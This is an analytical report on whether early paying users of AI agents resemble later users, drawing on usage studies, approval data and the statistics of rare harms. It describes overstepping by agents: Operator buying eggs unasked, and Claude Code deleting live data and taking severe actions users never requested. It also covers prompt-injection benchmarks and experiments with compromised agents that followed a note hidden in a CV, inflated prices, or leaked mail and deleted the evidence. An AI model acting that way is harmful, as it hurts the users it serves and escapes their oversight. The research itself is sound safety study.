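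OpenAI kept Operator on the Pro plan for almost six months but released ChatGPT agent to cheaper plans within days. It admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic similarly calls it a moving target and tells users that the risk is not zero. Both companies have nevertheless kept giving their agents more freedom, so neither treats a solution as a condition for release.

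One benchmark allows a rough comparison between their models. The security firm Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, an American government centre and several developers. It uses attacks that had worked on more than one model. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic published these results in its own system card. It tested Claude without added safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. The benchmark covers coding, desktop control and the use of other tools, but not browsing.

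## Are the people who pay for early access like those who come later?

Early users differ from later ones, but by less than the most striking figures suggest. They tend to use an AI product more, and more often for work, and they come disproportionately from rich countries. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published a comparison of early and later users for Operator, ChatGPT agent or Claude in Chrome. The best evidence comes from Perplexity, an AI search company that released a browser with a built-in agent in similar stages in 2025.

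### Four filters

Price, region, the developer's choice of testers and users' own interest all shape the early cohort, the people who have access during the limited stage. All four affected OpenAI's release of dots, its always-on agents, which it first offered only on its more expensive plans and outside most of Europe. On 19 November it began a test with a small group of Plus subscribers, and about two weeks later it opened dots to every Plus subscriber and to Europe, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Subscribers still had to choose to create a dot. When Engadget asked about free accounts, OpenAI had no date to give.

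Operator cost $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. That price kept out nearly all teenagers, who would have needed an adult to pay, and most people in poorer countries, where $200 is a far larger share of monthly income. It also kept out occasional users, because few people pay that much for something they use twice a month. The people who paid tended to have more money and enthusiasm, but neither makes a person careful with an agent.

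Even when a feature is free, its early users are people who heard about it, wanted it, and often joined a waitlist or installed something. People who distrust AI don't bother, and those who don't follow technology news may not know the feature exists. This selection weakens only when a developer turns a feature on by default, as Anthropic did for most paying customers with the browser in Claude Cowork, because the feature then reaches people who never asked for it.

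A developer's choice of testers can make the group more or less like later users. Anthropic asked people with safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups to stay out of its Chrome pilot, which would rule out, for example, a nurse with patient records open in another tab. But a developer could also make the group more like its eventual audience by seeking out beginners or speakers of less common languages. OpenAI never explained how it picked its voice testers, so nobody outside the company knows which effect its choice had.

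The effect of a regional limit on who gets early access depends on which countries the developer excludes. OpenAI restricted Operator to the United States, which kept out users in India. *ChatGPT Passes 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Base Grows* (CIOL, 2026) reports that by February 2026 India had about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and was OpenAI's second-largest market. When OpenAI excluded only Europe, as it did with dots, Indian subscribers could take part, but most native speakers of Danish or Hungarian could not.

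The region where a feature is first released affects which languages its early users speak. Over half of active ChatGPT users on individual plans now mainly use a language other than English, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026). Among languages with more than a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese grew fastest in June 2026. A group of American subscribers would include very few speakers of these languages.

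When a developer lifts a regional limit, its first users in the new countries aren't typical residents. Anthropic (2026) found that people in some poorer countries used Claude for more complex work than people in richer ones. Its explanation was that few people in those poorer countries use Claude, and most who do are technically skilled early adopters. A developer that opens a paid preview in such a country will probably get a handful of programmers and researchers.

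Minors are the least visible group. OpenAI's regular usage data covers only accounts with a declared age of 18 or over, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), so even its free-plan figures leave out anyone who gave a younger age.

### How few people pay

OpenAI said on 2 December 2026 that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, or about 8%, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The total includes business customers as well as individuals, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so it isn't comparable with the 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI reported in February. Adding the 9 million business users it reported that month puts the February share of paying users between 6% and 7%.

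For earlier dates there are only media estimates. IT之家 put the number of paying subscribers at about 15.5 million in late 2024 and 35 million in mid-2025, each roughly 5% of weekly users at the time. If these estimates are about right, the Plus subscribers who tried Advanced Voice Mode in 2024 were a more unusual group than Plus subscribers are today, and a feature released to "paying subscribers" in 2026 reaches a broader cross-section of users than it would have two years earlier, at the same price.

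These shares are approximate, because some people pay without using ChatGPT in a given week. They also combine very different customers. An employee may have a subscription because their company bought it, regardless of their own interest or willingness to pay. At the other extreme, Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, must be a much smaller share than 8%. The equivalent share for Claude is unclear. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it disclosed about 40 million customers but, according to Mediasat, didn't split them into consumers and businesses.

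### Perplexity's browser, before and after wide release

Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Perplexity's browser, Comet, and its built-in agent, which can book flights, send emails and make purchases. Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers on its $200 Max plan and to selected people from a waitlist. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan followed on 13 August, starting in the United States. University students got access on 3 September, and everyone else on 2 October. The prices and order closely match those of OpenAI's move from Operator to ChatGPT agent, except that OpenAI also changed the product between releases.

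The study covers millions of people and hundreds of millions of requests: everyone who used Comet on a desktop computer between 9 July and 22 October, apart from a few excluded groups. Yang and colleagues counted how many people used the agent at least once, and how many requests led it to control the browser or act in a connected app. The first four columns of the table come from their results and their account of the release. The last two are calculated from their figures.

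| Group, by date of access | Who got access | Share of all Comet users | Share of all agent requests | Days of access by 22 October | Agent requests per user per day (October group = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Max subscribers and selected people from the waitlist | 4.3% | 18.9% | 106 | 1.8 |
| 13 August | Pro subscribers, starting in the United States | 28.3% | 48.5% | 71 | 1.0 |
| 2 October | Everyone, worldwide | 67.4% | 32.7% | 21 | 1.0 |

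Yang and colleagues reported that the average person in the July group made nine times as many agent requests as the average person in the October group, and was twice as likely to use the agent at all. But the July group had five times as long to make requests. Per day of access, its average member made a little under twice as many as the average member of the October group. People in the August group, most of whom probably came through the $20 plan, made about as many per day as the October group.

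A second calculation gives much the same answer. About half of all agent requests came in the last three weeks, after 2 October, and the October group made 32.7% of the total. The two earlier groups must therefore have made the other 17% or so, about a third of the requests in those weeks. They were also about a third of the users, so people with early access and newcomers used the agent about equally often over that period.

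Both calculations are rough. Some early users had presumably given up by October, so the average may greatly understate use by those who stayed. Many newcomers joined partway through the three weeks, so the table overstates how much time they had. Their early use may also have reflected curiosity that later faded.

The study can't isolate the effect of price. The July group mixes people who paid $200 a month with people whom Perplexity picked from a waitlist, so its heavier use could come from income, enthusiasm or the company's selection. The table also doesn't list students separately, although they got access before the general release. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the subscription tiers determined who the early adopters were.

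The October group found and installed a new browser within three weeks of its general release, so it isn't a good stand-in for the eventual public. Yang and colleagues cautioned that their whole sample mainly reflects early adopters and expected the mix of users to change significantly. The gap between people in a paid preview and those who use a browser agent years later could be much wider than the one measured in the study.

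Perplexity surveyed some of its users in November 2025 to find out who these adopters were. The typical respondent was a man aged 35 or over with a full-time job in technology. Yang and colleagues didn't give the number of respondents or a breakdown. Anyone could use Comet by November, so the survey doesn't describe the paying cohort. Its result also fits poorly with their larger sample of 100,000 users, whose occupations an automated classifier inferred from their requests. People in digital technology were the largest group in that sample, but made up only 26.4% of it. Perhaps technology workers were more willing to answer a survey about a browser.

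How much people used the agent, and what they used it for, varied by occupation. People in digital technology made 29.6% of agent requests, slightly more than their share of users. Healthcare workers made up 4.9% of users but 3.3% of requests, and public service and safety workers made up 3.4% of users but 1.8% of requests. Shopping accounted for a quarter of requests from people in advanced manufacturing, but under a tenth of those from people in technology. Learning and research made up 43% of students' requests, more than any other topic. Across all users, the most common task was help with course exercises.

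A cohort of mostly software engineers would therefore use an agent on different websites. This matters for safety because many failures are specific to a site or a kind of task. Operator misread a minus sign on an internet provider's page and bought eggs on a grocery site, and a group that rarely shopped would have taken longer to find either problem.

Countries differed more than occupations. Across the 100 countries with the most agent users, the number of users per million people correlated strongly with income per head (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with average years of education (0.75). Most of the people in the data joined after Comet opened to everyone, so the price of early access can't fully explain this pattern. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, lists similar results for ChatGPT and Claude, but notes that most of this research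 covers American platforms. People in China or elsewhere may use agents from local companies that these studies don't count.

Five of the six people who wrote the Comet study work at Perplexity. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difference between early and late users, and outsiders could not have seen the data. The exclusions are a bigger concern. The study left out business customers, anyone who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training, and anyone who deleted their account during the study. Someone who deleted their account because the agent sent the wrong email would therefore be missing from the results. The paper compares how much people used the agent, not how often it failed. Yang and colleagues planned to study failures later.

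### What people do as an audience grows

Studies of the two big chatbots cover far more people than the Comet study, but they measure conversation in general and don't follow one risky feature as its release expands from a small group to a large one. They help mainly by suggesting which way users change.

Anthropic compared a week of conversations in February 2026 with data from November 2025. The ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude's website and apps. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42%, while coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Anthropic interpreted this as an ordinary adoption curve, in which the first users concentrate on a few valuable tasks such as coding and later users bring a wider range of tasks. It also reported that growing sign-ups from around February had brought in more casual users.

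Other things changed at the same time. Programmers were moving their work from the chatbot to Claude Code, which by itself would make the remaining conversations more varied. Students in some countries were on holiday during the February week, which partly explains the drop in coursework. A wider audience also doesn't reliably produce a wider spread of tasks from one quarter to the next, since an earlier Anthropic report found that the share of the top ten tasks rose slightly in the previous three months, from 23% to 24%, while Claude was also growing.

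Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work than newer users. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations among people who had joined a year earlier, compared with 44% among the newest users. The requests most typical of long-standing users included AI research, managing versions of software code, and startup fundraising, while newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and ideas for party food.

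Six points is a modest gap, and length of use doesn't show whether someone pays. A free user who signed up in 2023 counts as long-standing, while someone who bought a Max subscription last week counts as new. Anthropic also acknowledged that its data excluded people who had joined a year earlier and since left, perhaps because Claude didn't work well for them.

OpenAI's data also support this for the period when ChatGPT was growing fastest. Its economists and David Deming of Harvard studied 1.5 million conversations for a working paper, which OpenAI summarised in 2025. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use on the Free, Plus and Pro plans in about a year, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. By September 2026 the share was about 68% in OpenAI's newer monthly data, so the shift towards personal use seems to have levelled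 off.

Comparing the two data sets is risky, though. According to Search Engine Journal, the working paper put requests for information at 24% of use in mid-2025, while the newer series gives 18.3% for June of that year. OpenAI used the same classifier instructions both times, but the sampling differed, since the researchers had taken one message from each conversation for the working paper. Because these two estimates from the same company differ by about six points, a gap of that size between two groups of users from different studies means very little.

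OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) is the closest public source to a direct comparison of paying users with everyone else. It tracks how likely messages on each individual plan are to be about work, from September 2024 onwards. This could show whether subscribers use ChatGPT for different purposes from free users. It would reveal little about agents, because it classifies messages rather than agents' actions on websites, and it excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all business use. OpenAI notes that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

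Some of the gap between early and later users closes with experience. After six months on ChatGPT, people send about 50% more messages a day and try about twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI data reported by Search Engine Journal. The data come from a small sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. In the Comet study, requests to the agent also moved over time from travel and entertainment towards work, learning and careers. So a newcomer may behave much like an early adopter after half a year. But each wave of new users still goes through its first weeks, when people know least about what an agent might do.

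### Why an unusual cohort may still be useful

An unrepresentative group can still be good at finding problems, because rare faults take many requests to find and heavy users make more requests per person. The July group in the Comet study was 4.3% of users and made 18.9% of the requests. If an agent fails in one request in 10,000, 1,000 people who each make ten requests a week should meet the fault about once a week. At half that rate of use, it would take about two weeks. Faults like this don't depend much on who is asking, so it matters little for finding them that enthusiasts are unusual.

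Experienced users also spread their use over slightly more tasks. Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of long-standing customers' use and 22.2% of newer customers'. The difference is small, but it is evidence against the idea that early adopters do only a few specialised things. People who know a product well can also tell when something has gone wrong, and some of them report it. A paying security researcher found a way to make Operator leak personal data, which a typical free user wouldn't have tried to do.

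*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines how individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own employees use Codex. The employees have no usage limits and share tips with one another, and the study presents their behaviour as a view of what use may look like once obstacles to adoption are minimal. If that is right, developers can study unusually heavy users to find problems before they reach everyone else.

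The argument works for faults that anyone could trigger, but works badly for those that arise from a particular kind of user. Anthropic found that conversations with long-standing customers were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or 3 to 4 points after controlling for the kind of task and factors such as country. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, so the size of the gap is uncertain. One explanation is that experienced users have learned how to phrase requests, and so would unknowingly avoid some of the failures that a beginner would run into. For example, Operator bought the eggs after a loosely worded instruction, and someone used to working with agents might have told it not to buy anything.

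Beginners are also hard for outsiders to recruit. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers watched 31 people each attempt two tasks with Operator or Manus, another commercial agent, in one-hour sessions. All 31 were new to agents of this kind, which makes them closer to later users than most Pro subscribers were. But the researchers recruited them through X, LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Most already used chatbots frequently, and 23 were men. These participants were also self-selected by interest, even though nobody had to pay for a subscription.

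Heavy users will probably find more faults per person, since July users of Comet each made nearly twice as many requests a day and a few points' difference in success would not cancel that out. But extra requests don't reveal a fault that no one in the cohort can trigger. OpenAI could have collected twice as many English requests from American subscribers without learning whether Operator asks for confirmation when a shop's checkout page is in Burmese, or how it treats a 15-year-old.

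## Do early users supervise agents and run into harm differently?

Heavy users may find more faults, but whether a fault causes harm depends partly on who is supervising the agent. Operator's confirmations and watch mode worked only if someone read the screen, understood it and stepped in when necessary. If early and later users supervise differently, a preview with few accidents may be weak evidence about the safety of the wider release.

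Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published accident rates for early and later users, so the best substitutes are laboratory experiments and usage data from Claude Code. Experienced Claude Code users give it more freedom than new users, but also interrupt it more. In the experiments, most people missed most of the problems, and frequent agent users did no better than occasional ones.

### Approving and interrupting

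Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could turn these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the tool for fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

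More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people move from checking each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

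An interruption isn't necessarily a safety measure, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by cause, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, users already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but Anthropic didn't count those separately.

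Approval rates are just as hard to interpret, because they don't measure supervision at other times. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four kinds of oversight among software developers: limiting the agent before it starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Someone who confines Claude to a copy of a project and reads every change afterwards can reasonably approve everything in between.

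The experienced group was also very unusual. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably stopped long before that. The rise from 20% to 40% may partly reflect who stayed, and some of those users may have trusted Claude from the start. Anthropic also suggested that new users, who start with approvals switched on, may take time to change the setting, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

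Nearly all of this is programming, which is easier to supervise than most work because a programmer can run the code and undo a bad change. Nobody can test a hotel booking that way. Even new users of Claude Code may have little in common with someone who asks a browser agent to buy groceries, since Anthropic reports that the tool's users now average 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic found that its agent's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They became somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons, that the larger group of users was more varied and that people were returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the first explanation is right, earlier users gave the agent more freedom than later ones.

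### Approving by habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. How people respond to the rare harmful command matters more.

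Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, similar to the classifier that screens Claude's actions in the browser, blocked 89% of the same commands.

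The testers had no code of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also didn't explain how it chose when to introduce the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly got through more requests, some of the fall from 17% to 5% would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. The company also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to justify replacing the requests with its automated check. Even with generous allowances for these problems, very few testers were reading the requests closely.

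Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use, though the evidence is weaker. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live service, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their projects or their caution.

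The comparison is with typical users, and a careful user might do better. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that the automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrote that switching to the check would arguably be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, but didn't estimate how many people do. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission requests at some point or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

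These results apply less directly to Operator, which asked only before consequential steps, whereas Claude Code may ask a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day. People seem to pay more attention when a request is rare or calls for judgement. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, although many of those rejections presumably reflect preference, not danger. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirmations during a task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. A few well-placed questions therefore need not annoy people into ignoring them.

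### Recognising a bad action

Users who pay attention to an agent's work still have to recognise its mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed in two, and code with a hidden error in two. The code with the hidden error passed the built-in checks, but the instructions had warned that these covered only basic functions.

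Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. Beginners fixed 16.7% of theirs, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but it is plausible that more advanced programmers fix more errors. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

This matters for paid previews because they attract people interested in AI, and that interest is more closely related to experience with agents than to knowledge of the task. A programmer with a Pro subscription may spot a bug that a beginner would miss, but that skill won't help them notice a medication reminder set for the wrong date. A nurse who has never used an agent might notice the error at once.

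The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a hidden error. In 79% of cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better sign, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A developer that asked its early users whether they had checked the agent's work and felt sure of it would learn little about the errors they had missed.

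A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one that had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 errors. When a task done correctly came in between, they fixed one of 11. This comparison included only 18 people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

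If this holds outside the laboratory, early users have an advantage unrelated to who they are, because an unfinished agent's frequent failures keep reminding them to check it. Later users get a more reliable agent with fewer reminders, so they would be more likely to miss the failures that remain.

People are even worse at noticing that someone has turned an agent against them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each completed three tasks from a set of nine, using agents that the researchers had already compromised. One agent ranked job candidates by following a note hidden in a CV, and another inflated the price of a travel option to favour a competitor. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

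With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered yes or weren't sure. A reminder beside every reply raised this to 20%, and an alert that stopped work when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25%. Only 2.7% of participants could describe the attack correctly. These rates were low partly because of what participants could see. For instance, the compromised mail agent leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence, so even a careful check of the finished inbox would not reveal the leak.

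Li and colleagues described an "expert's paradox" because technical professionals noticed less than general users. With the disclaimer alone, the rates were 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for general users, or roughly five people out of 69 and eleven out of 114, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of sizes for the three warning groups, so its percentages are somewhat uncertain. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave people no visible protection. The general users were also well educated and mostly used AI often, so the results don't show how a complete newcomer would do.

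People who noticed something had trusted AI slightly less beforehand than those who noticed nothing, averaging 3.68 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale. People who pay for an early agent probably trust AI more than most, so on this evidence they may be a little worse than later users at noticing an attack.

### Watching the agent work

The closest experiment to Operator's watch mode is in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as pre-ticked boxes. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause the video, or skip ahead to show that they disagreed with the agent's actions.

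Tang and colleagues wrote that supervising Operator helped people avoid manipulation in 14 of 16 cases, but their results show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. Some gains were large. Participants avoided harmful default settings a third of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when watching the agent. But they avoided forced registration on websites less often when watching the agent, 25% of the time compared with 40% alone. Each percentage is based on about eleven people, so one or two people could account for the smaller changes.

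Participants avoided more of the tricks when supervising an agent than when working alone, but they noticed fewer of them. They reported no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They tended to follow the agent's focus and miss the rest of the page. Much of the improvement in avoidance came from people ending a task because the agent had done something unexpected, like skipping the terms and conditions. A subscriber who wants a flight booked has more reason to let the agent carry on than a participant who loses nothing by abandoning the task.

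When Operator asked for approval before a step such as placing an order, participants almost always looked at what it was about to do. This result is more encouraging about confirmations than those from Claude Code, but the sessions lasted only about an hour, so people had little time to get bored.

Users who watch an agent closely can still misunderstand what it is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants followed the agent attentively, but seven lost track of whether it was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. One expected a single item in the shopping cart at checkout and found four. Giving users more information doesn't always help. Some of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's explanations of its reasoning because there was too much to read.

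### Which way the bias runs

Early and later users probably miss agents' mistakes for different reasons. An experienced programmer can often tell when an agent is going wrong, but may have stopped watching or turned off approval requests. A beginner is more likely to keep approvals on and watch the screen, but won't always recognize a wrong step. Neither habit is clearly safer, and the risk depends on the task. In coding, experts' skill probably makes up for their inattention. On a shopping site or a government form, early adopters have less of an advantage in skill and may well be just as inattentive.

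Product changes can also make what a company learned about how early users supervise agents obsolete. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. With this default, a new subscriber would not normally approve each action. Early users' responses to thousands of approval requests are little help in predicting the behavior of someone who rarely sees one, and the risk to that person depends more on what the check misses.

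User supervision doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because the person watching the agent is the one causing the harm. A price of $200 a month should discourage casual spammers more than fraudsters who expect to earn it back. Asking users to confirm actions doesn't help with emotional dependence either, since no single action needs approval. The studies of ChatGPT's voice mode linked dependence to long daily use, so a group of heavy voice users would make it look more common than it is, while a group that subscribed for work would make it look less common.

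The youngest participants in the experiments by Dissanayake, Li and Tang and their colleagues were 18 or 19, so the results are not evidence of how a 14-year-old would respond to a request for approval. Expensive previews also mostly leave out minors.

The table gives the likely direction of the bias for each hazard. Risks are per task or conversation unless described as per person, because early users do more with an agent and may each have more accidents even if every task is safer.

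| Hazard | What a paying cohort probably does to the estimate of later risk | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken actions | Understates it per task, but may overstate it per person | Advanced programmers fixed more hidden errors than beginners, and long-standing Claude customers had slightly more successful conversations. The first users of Perplexity's agent made nearly twice as many requests a day as later ones | Moderate for coding, low for shopping and paperwork |
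| Prompt injection | Understates it | Few people noticed a compromised agent, and technical professionals did no better. Anthropic asked people with sensitive setups to stay out of its browser pilot, and attackers gain more as the audience grows. Early users' habit of approving everything pushes the other way | Moderate about the direction, low about the size, because no developer has published how many attacks its users met |
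| Deliberate misuse | Understates it, especially if the developer picks the users | Anthropic found some advertising spam in a beta open to any developer. Nobody has published misuse rates by price plan | Low to moderate |
| Emotional dependence | Could do either | Signs of emotional involvement were concentrated among a small share of heavy voice users, while personal use of ChatGPT grew as its audience did | Low |
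| Harm to minors | Understates it | Few minors can buy an expensive plan, and neither OpenAI's regular usage data nor the experiments include anyone known to be under 18 | High about the direction, none about the size |

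## What can a small release not detect?

A small group of early users would miss most rare harms even if they were just like later users. Suppose Anthropic had picked its first 1,000 browser testers at random from everyone who would later use the extension, and none had come to harm. The risk to later users could still be considerable, and a short calculation gives its upper limit.

### No incidents among 1,000 users

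Assume that a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. One user escapes it with probability 1 − p, so all n users escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, works well for groups of more than about 30.

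If 1,000 users have no incidents, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3%. Among 100 million people, roughly the number who now pay for ChatGPT, 0.3% is 300,000. Anthropic's second group of 10,000 testers could have lowered the upper limit to 0.03%, or 30,000 of those 100 million people.

If the rate of a harm is known, the same formula gives the chance that a group of a given size includes at least one victim.

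| Share of users harmed | Chance of a case among 1,000 users | Among 10,000 users | Among 100,000 users | People harmed among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 1,000 |

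A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in a pilot of 1,000 people. A developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If one incident did occur among 1,000 users, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 40,000 to one in 180.

These figures assume that the developer would notice every case. Drug trials have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many patients it studied, and for how long. If only one harmed user in ten reports the problem, and the developer doesn't find the others in its own records, the true rate could be 3% even with no reports from 1,000 users. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report that they had no burglaries. Burglary there is probably rare, but the same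 answer from only 10% of residents would be much weaker evidence. Most users of a preview never write to the developer, so a lack of complaints is closer to the 10% case.

The length of the pilot matters too, because the risk to each person grows with use. If 1,000 testers each gave an agent ten tasks a week for three weeks, it would do 30,000 tasks. If there were no incidents and the tasks were independent, the upper limit on the incident rate would be one in 10,000 tasks. Someone who kept up that pace for a year would give the agent 520 tasks, so the pilot couldn't rule out that one regular user in twenty would come to harm within a year. Some harms also take longer than three weeks to develop. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a difficult long-term challenge, because the signs may be scattered across many messages.

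Users and their tasks are rarely independent samples. If 1,000 American testers do most of their shopping on the same ten websites, they mostly test those ten checkout pages repeatedly, and a fault on an eleventh can go unnoticed however many orders they place.

The limit is also much weaker for any one group of users. If 50 of the 1,000 testers were over 70 and none of them were harmed, the limit for people over 70 would be about 6%. A review of how to interpret evidence on drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024), warns that an average effect can hide large differences between groups of patients.

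### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15%, partly the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the first group was about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

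Finding no cases among 1,000 people doesn't rule out a rate of up to 0.3%, and all three rates are below that. In any one week, a random group of 1,000 ChatGPT users would have an even chance of including nobody with signs of psychosis or mania. For each of the other two categories, that chance would be about 22%.

These are rates of distress among users, and OpenAI did not estimate how much of that distress ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, which makes a harmful effect harder to detect. By contrast, when Operator bought eggs without asking, it was clear without statistics that Operator was responsible. If a new voice feature doubled the rate of emotional attachment from 0.15% to 0.3%, the expected number of cases among 1,000 users would rise from 1.5 to 3, a difference that chance alone often produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling,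 a developer would need about 16,000 people with the feature and as many without it.

False alarms also make rare problems harder to detect. OpenAI compared its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones even when it is highly accurate. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected users, a group of 1,000 would have about ten false alarms and, on average, less than one real case of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

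OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, automated graders found that 97% of the updated GPT-5 model's responses followed OpenAI's policy, compared with 50% for the previous version. Only about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show heightened attachment, so most random samples of 1,000 messages would contain none. But OpenAI can write difficult test cases only for situations it already knows about.

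### What a small group measures well

A small release can measure frequent events well, such as false alarms from Operator's prompt injection monitor. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens (0.34%). If false alarms are independent across screens, a 50-screen task has about a 15% chance of at least one false pause (1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁵⁰). If 1,000 users each ran one such task, about 155 would see a pause, and the developer could estimate the share of tasks affected to within two or three percentage points.

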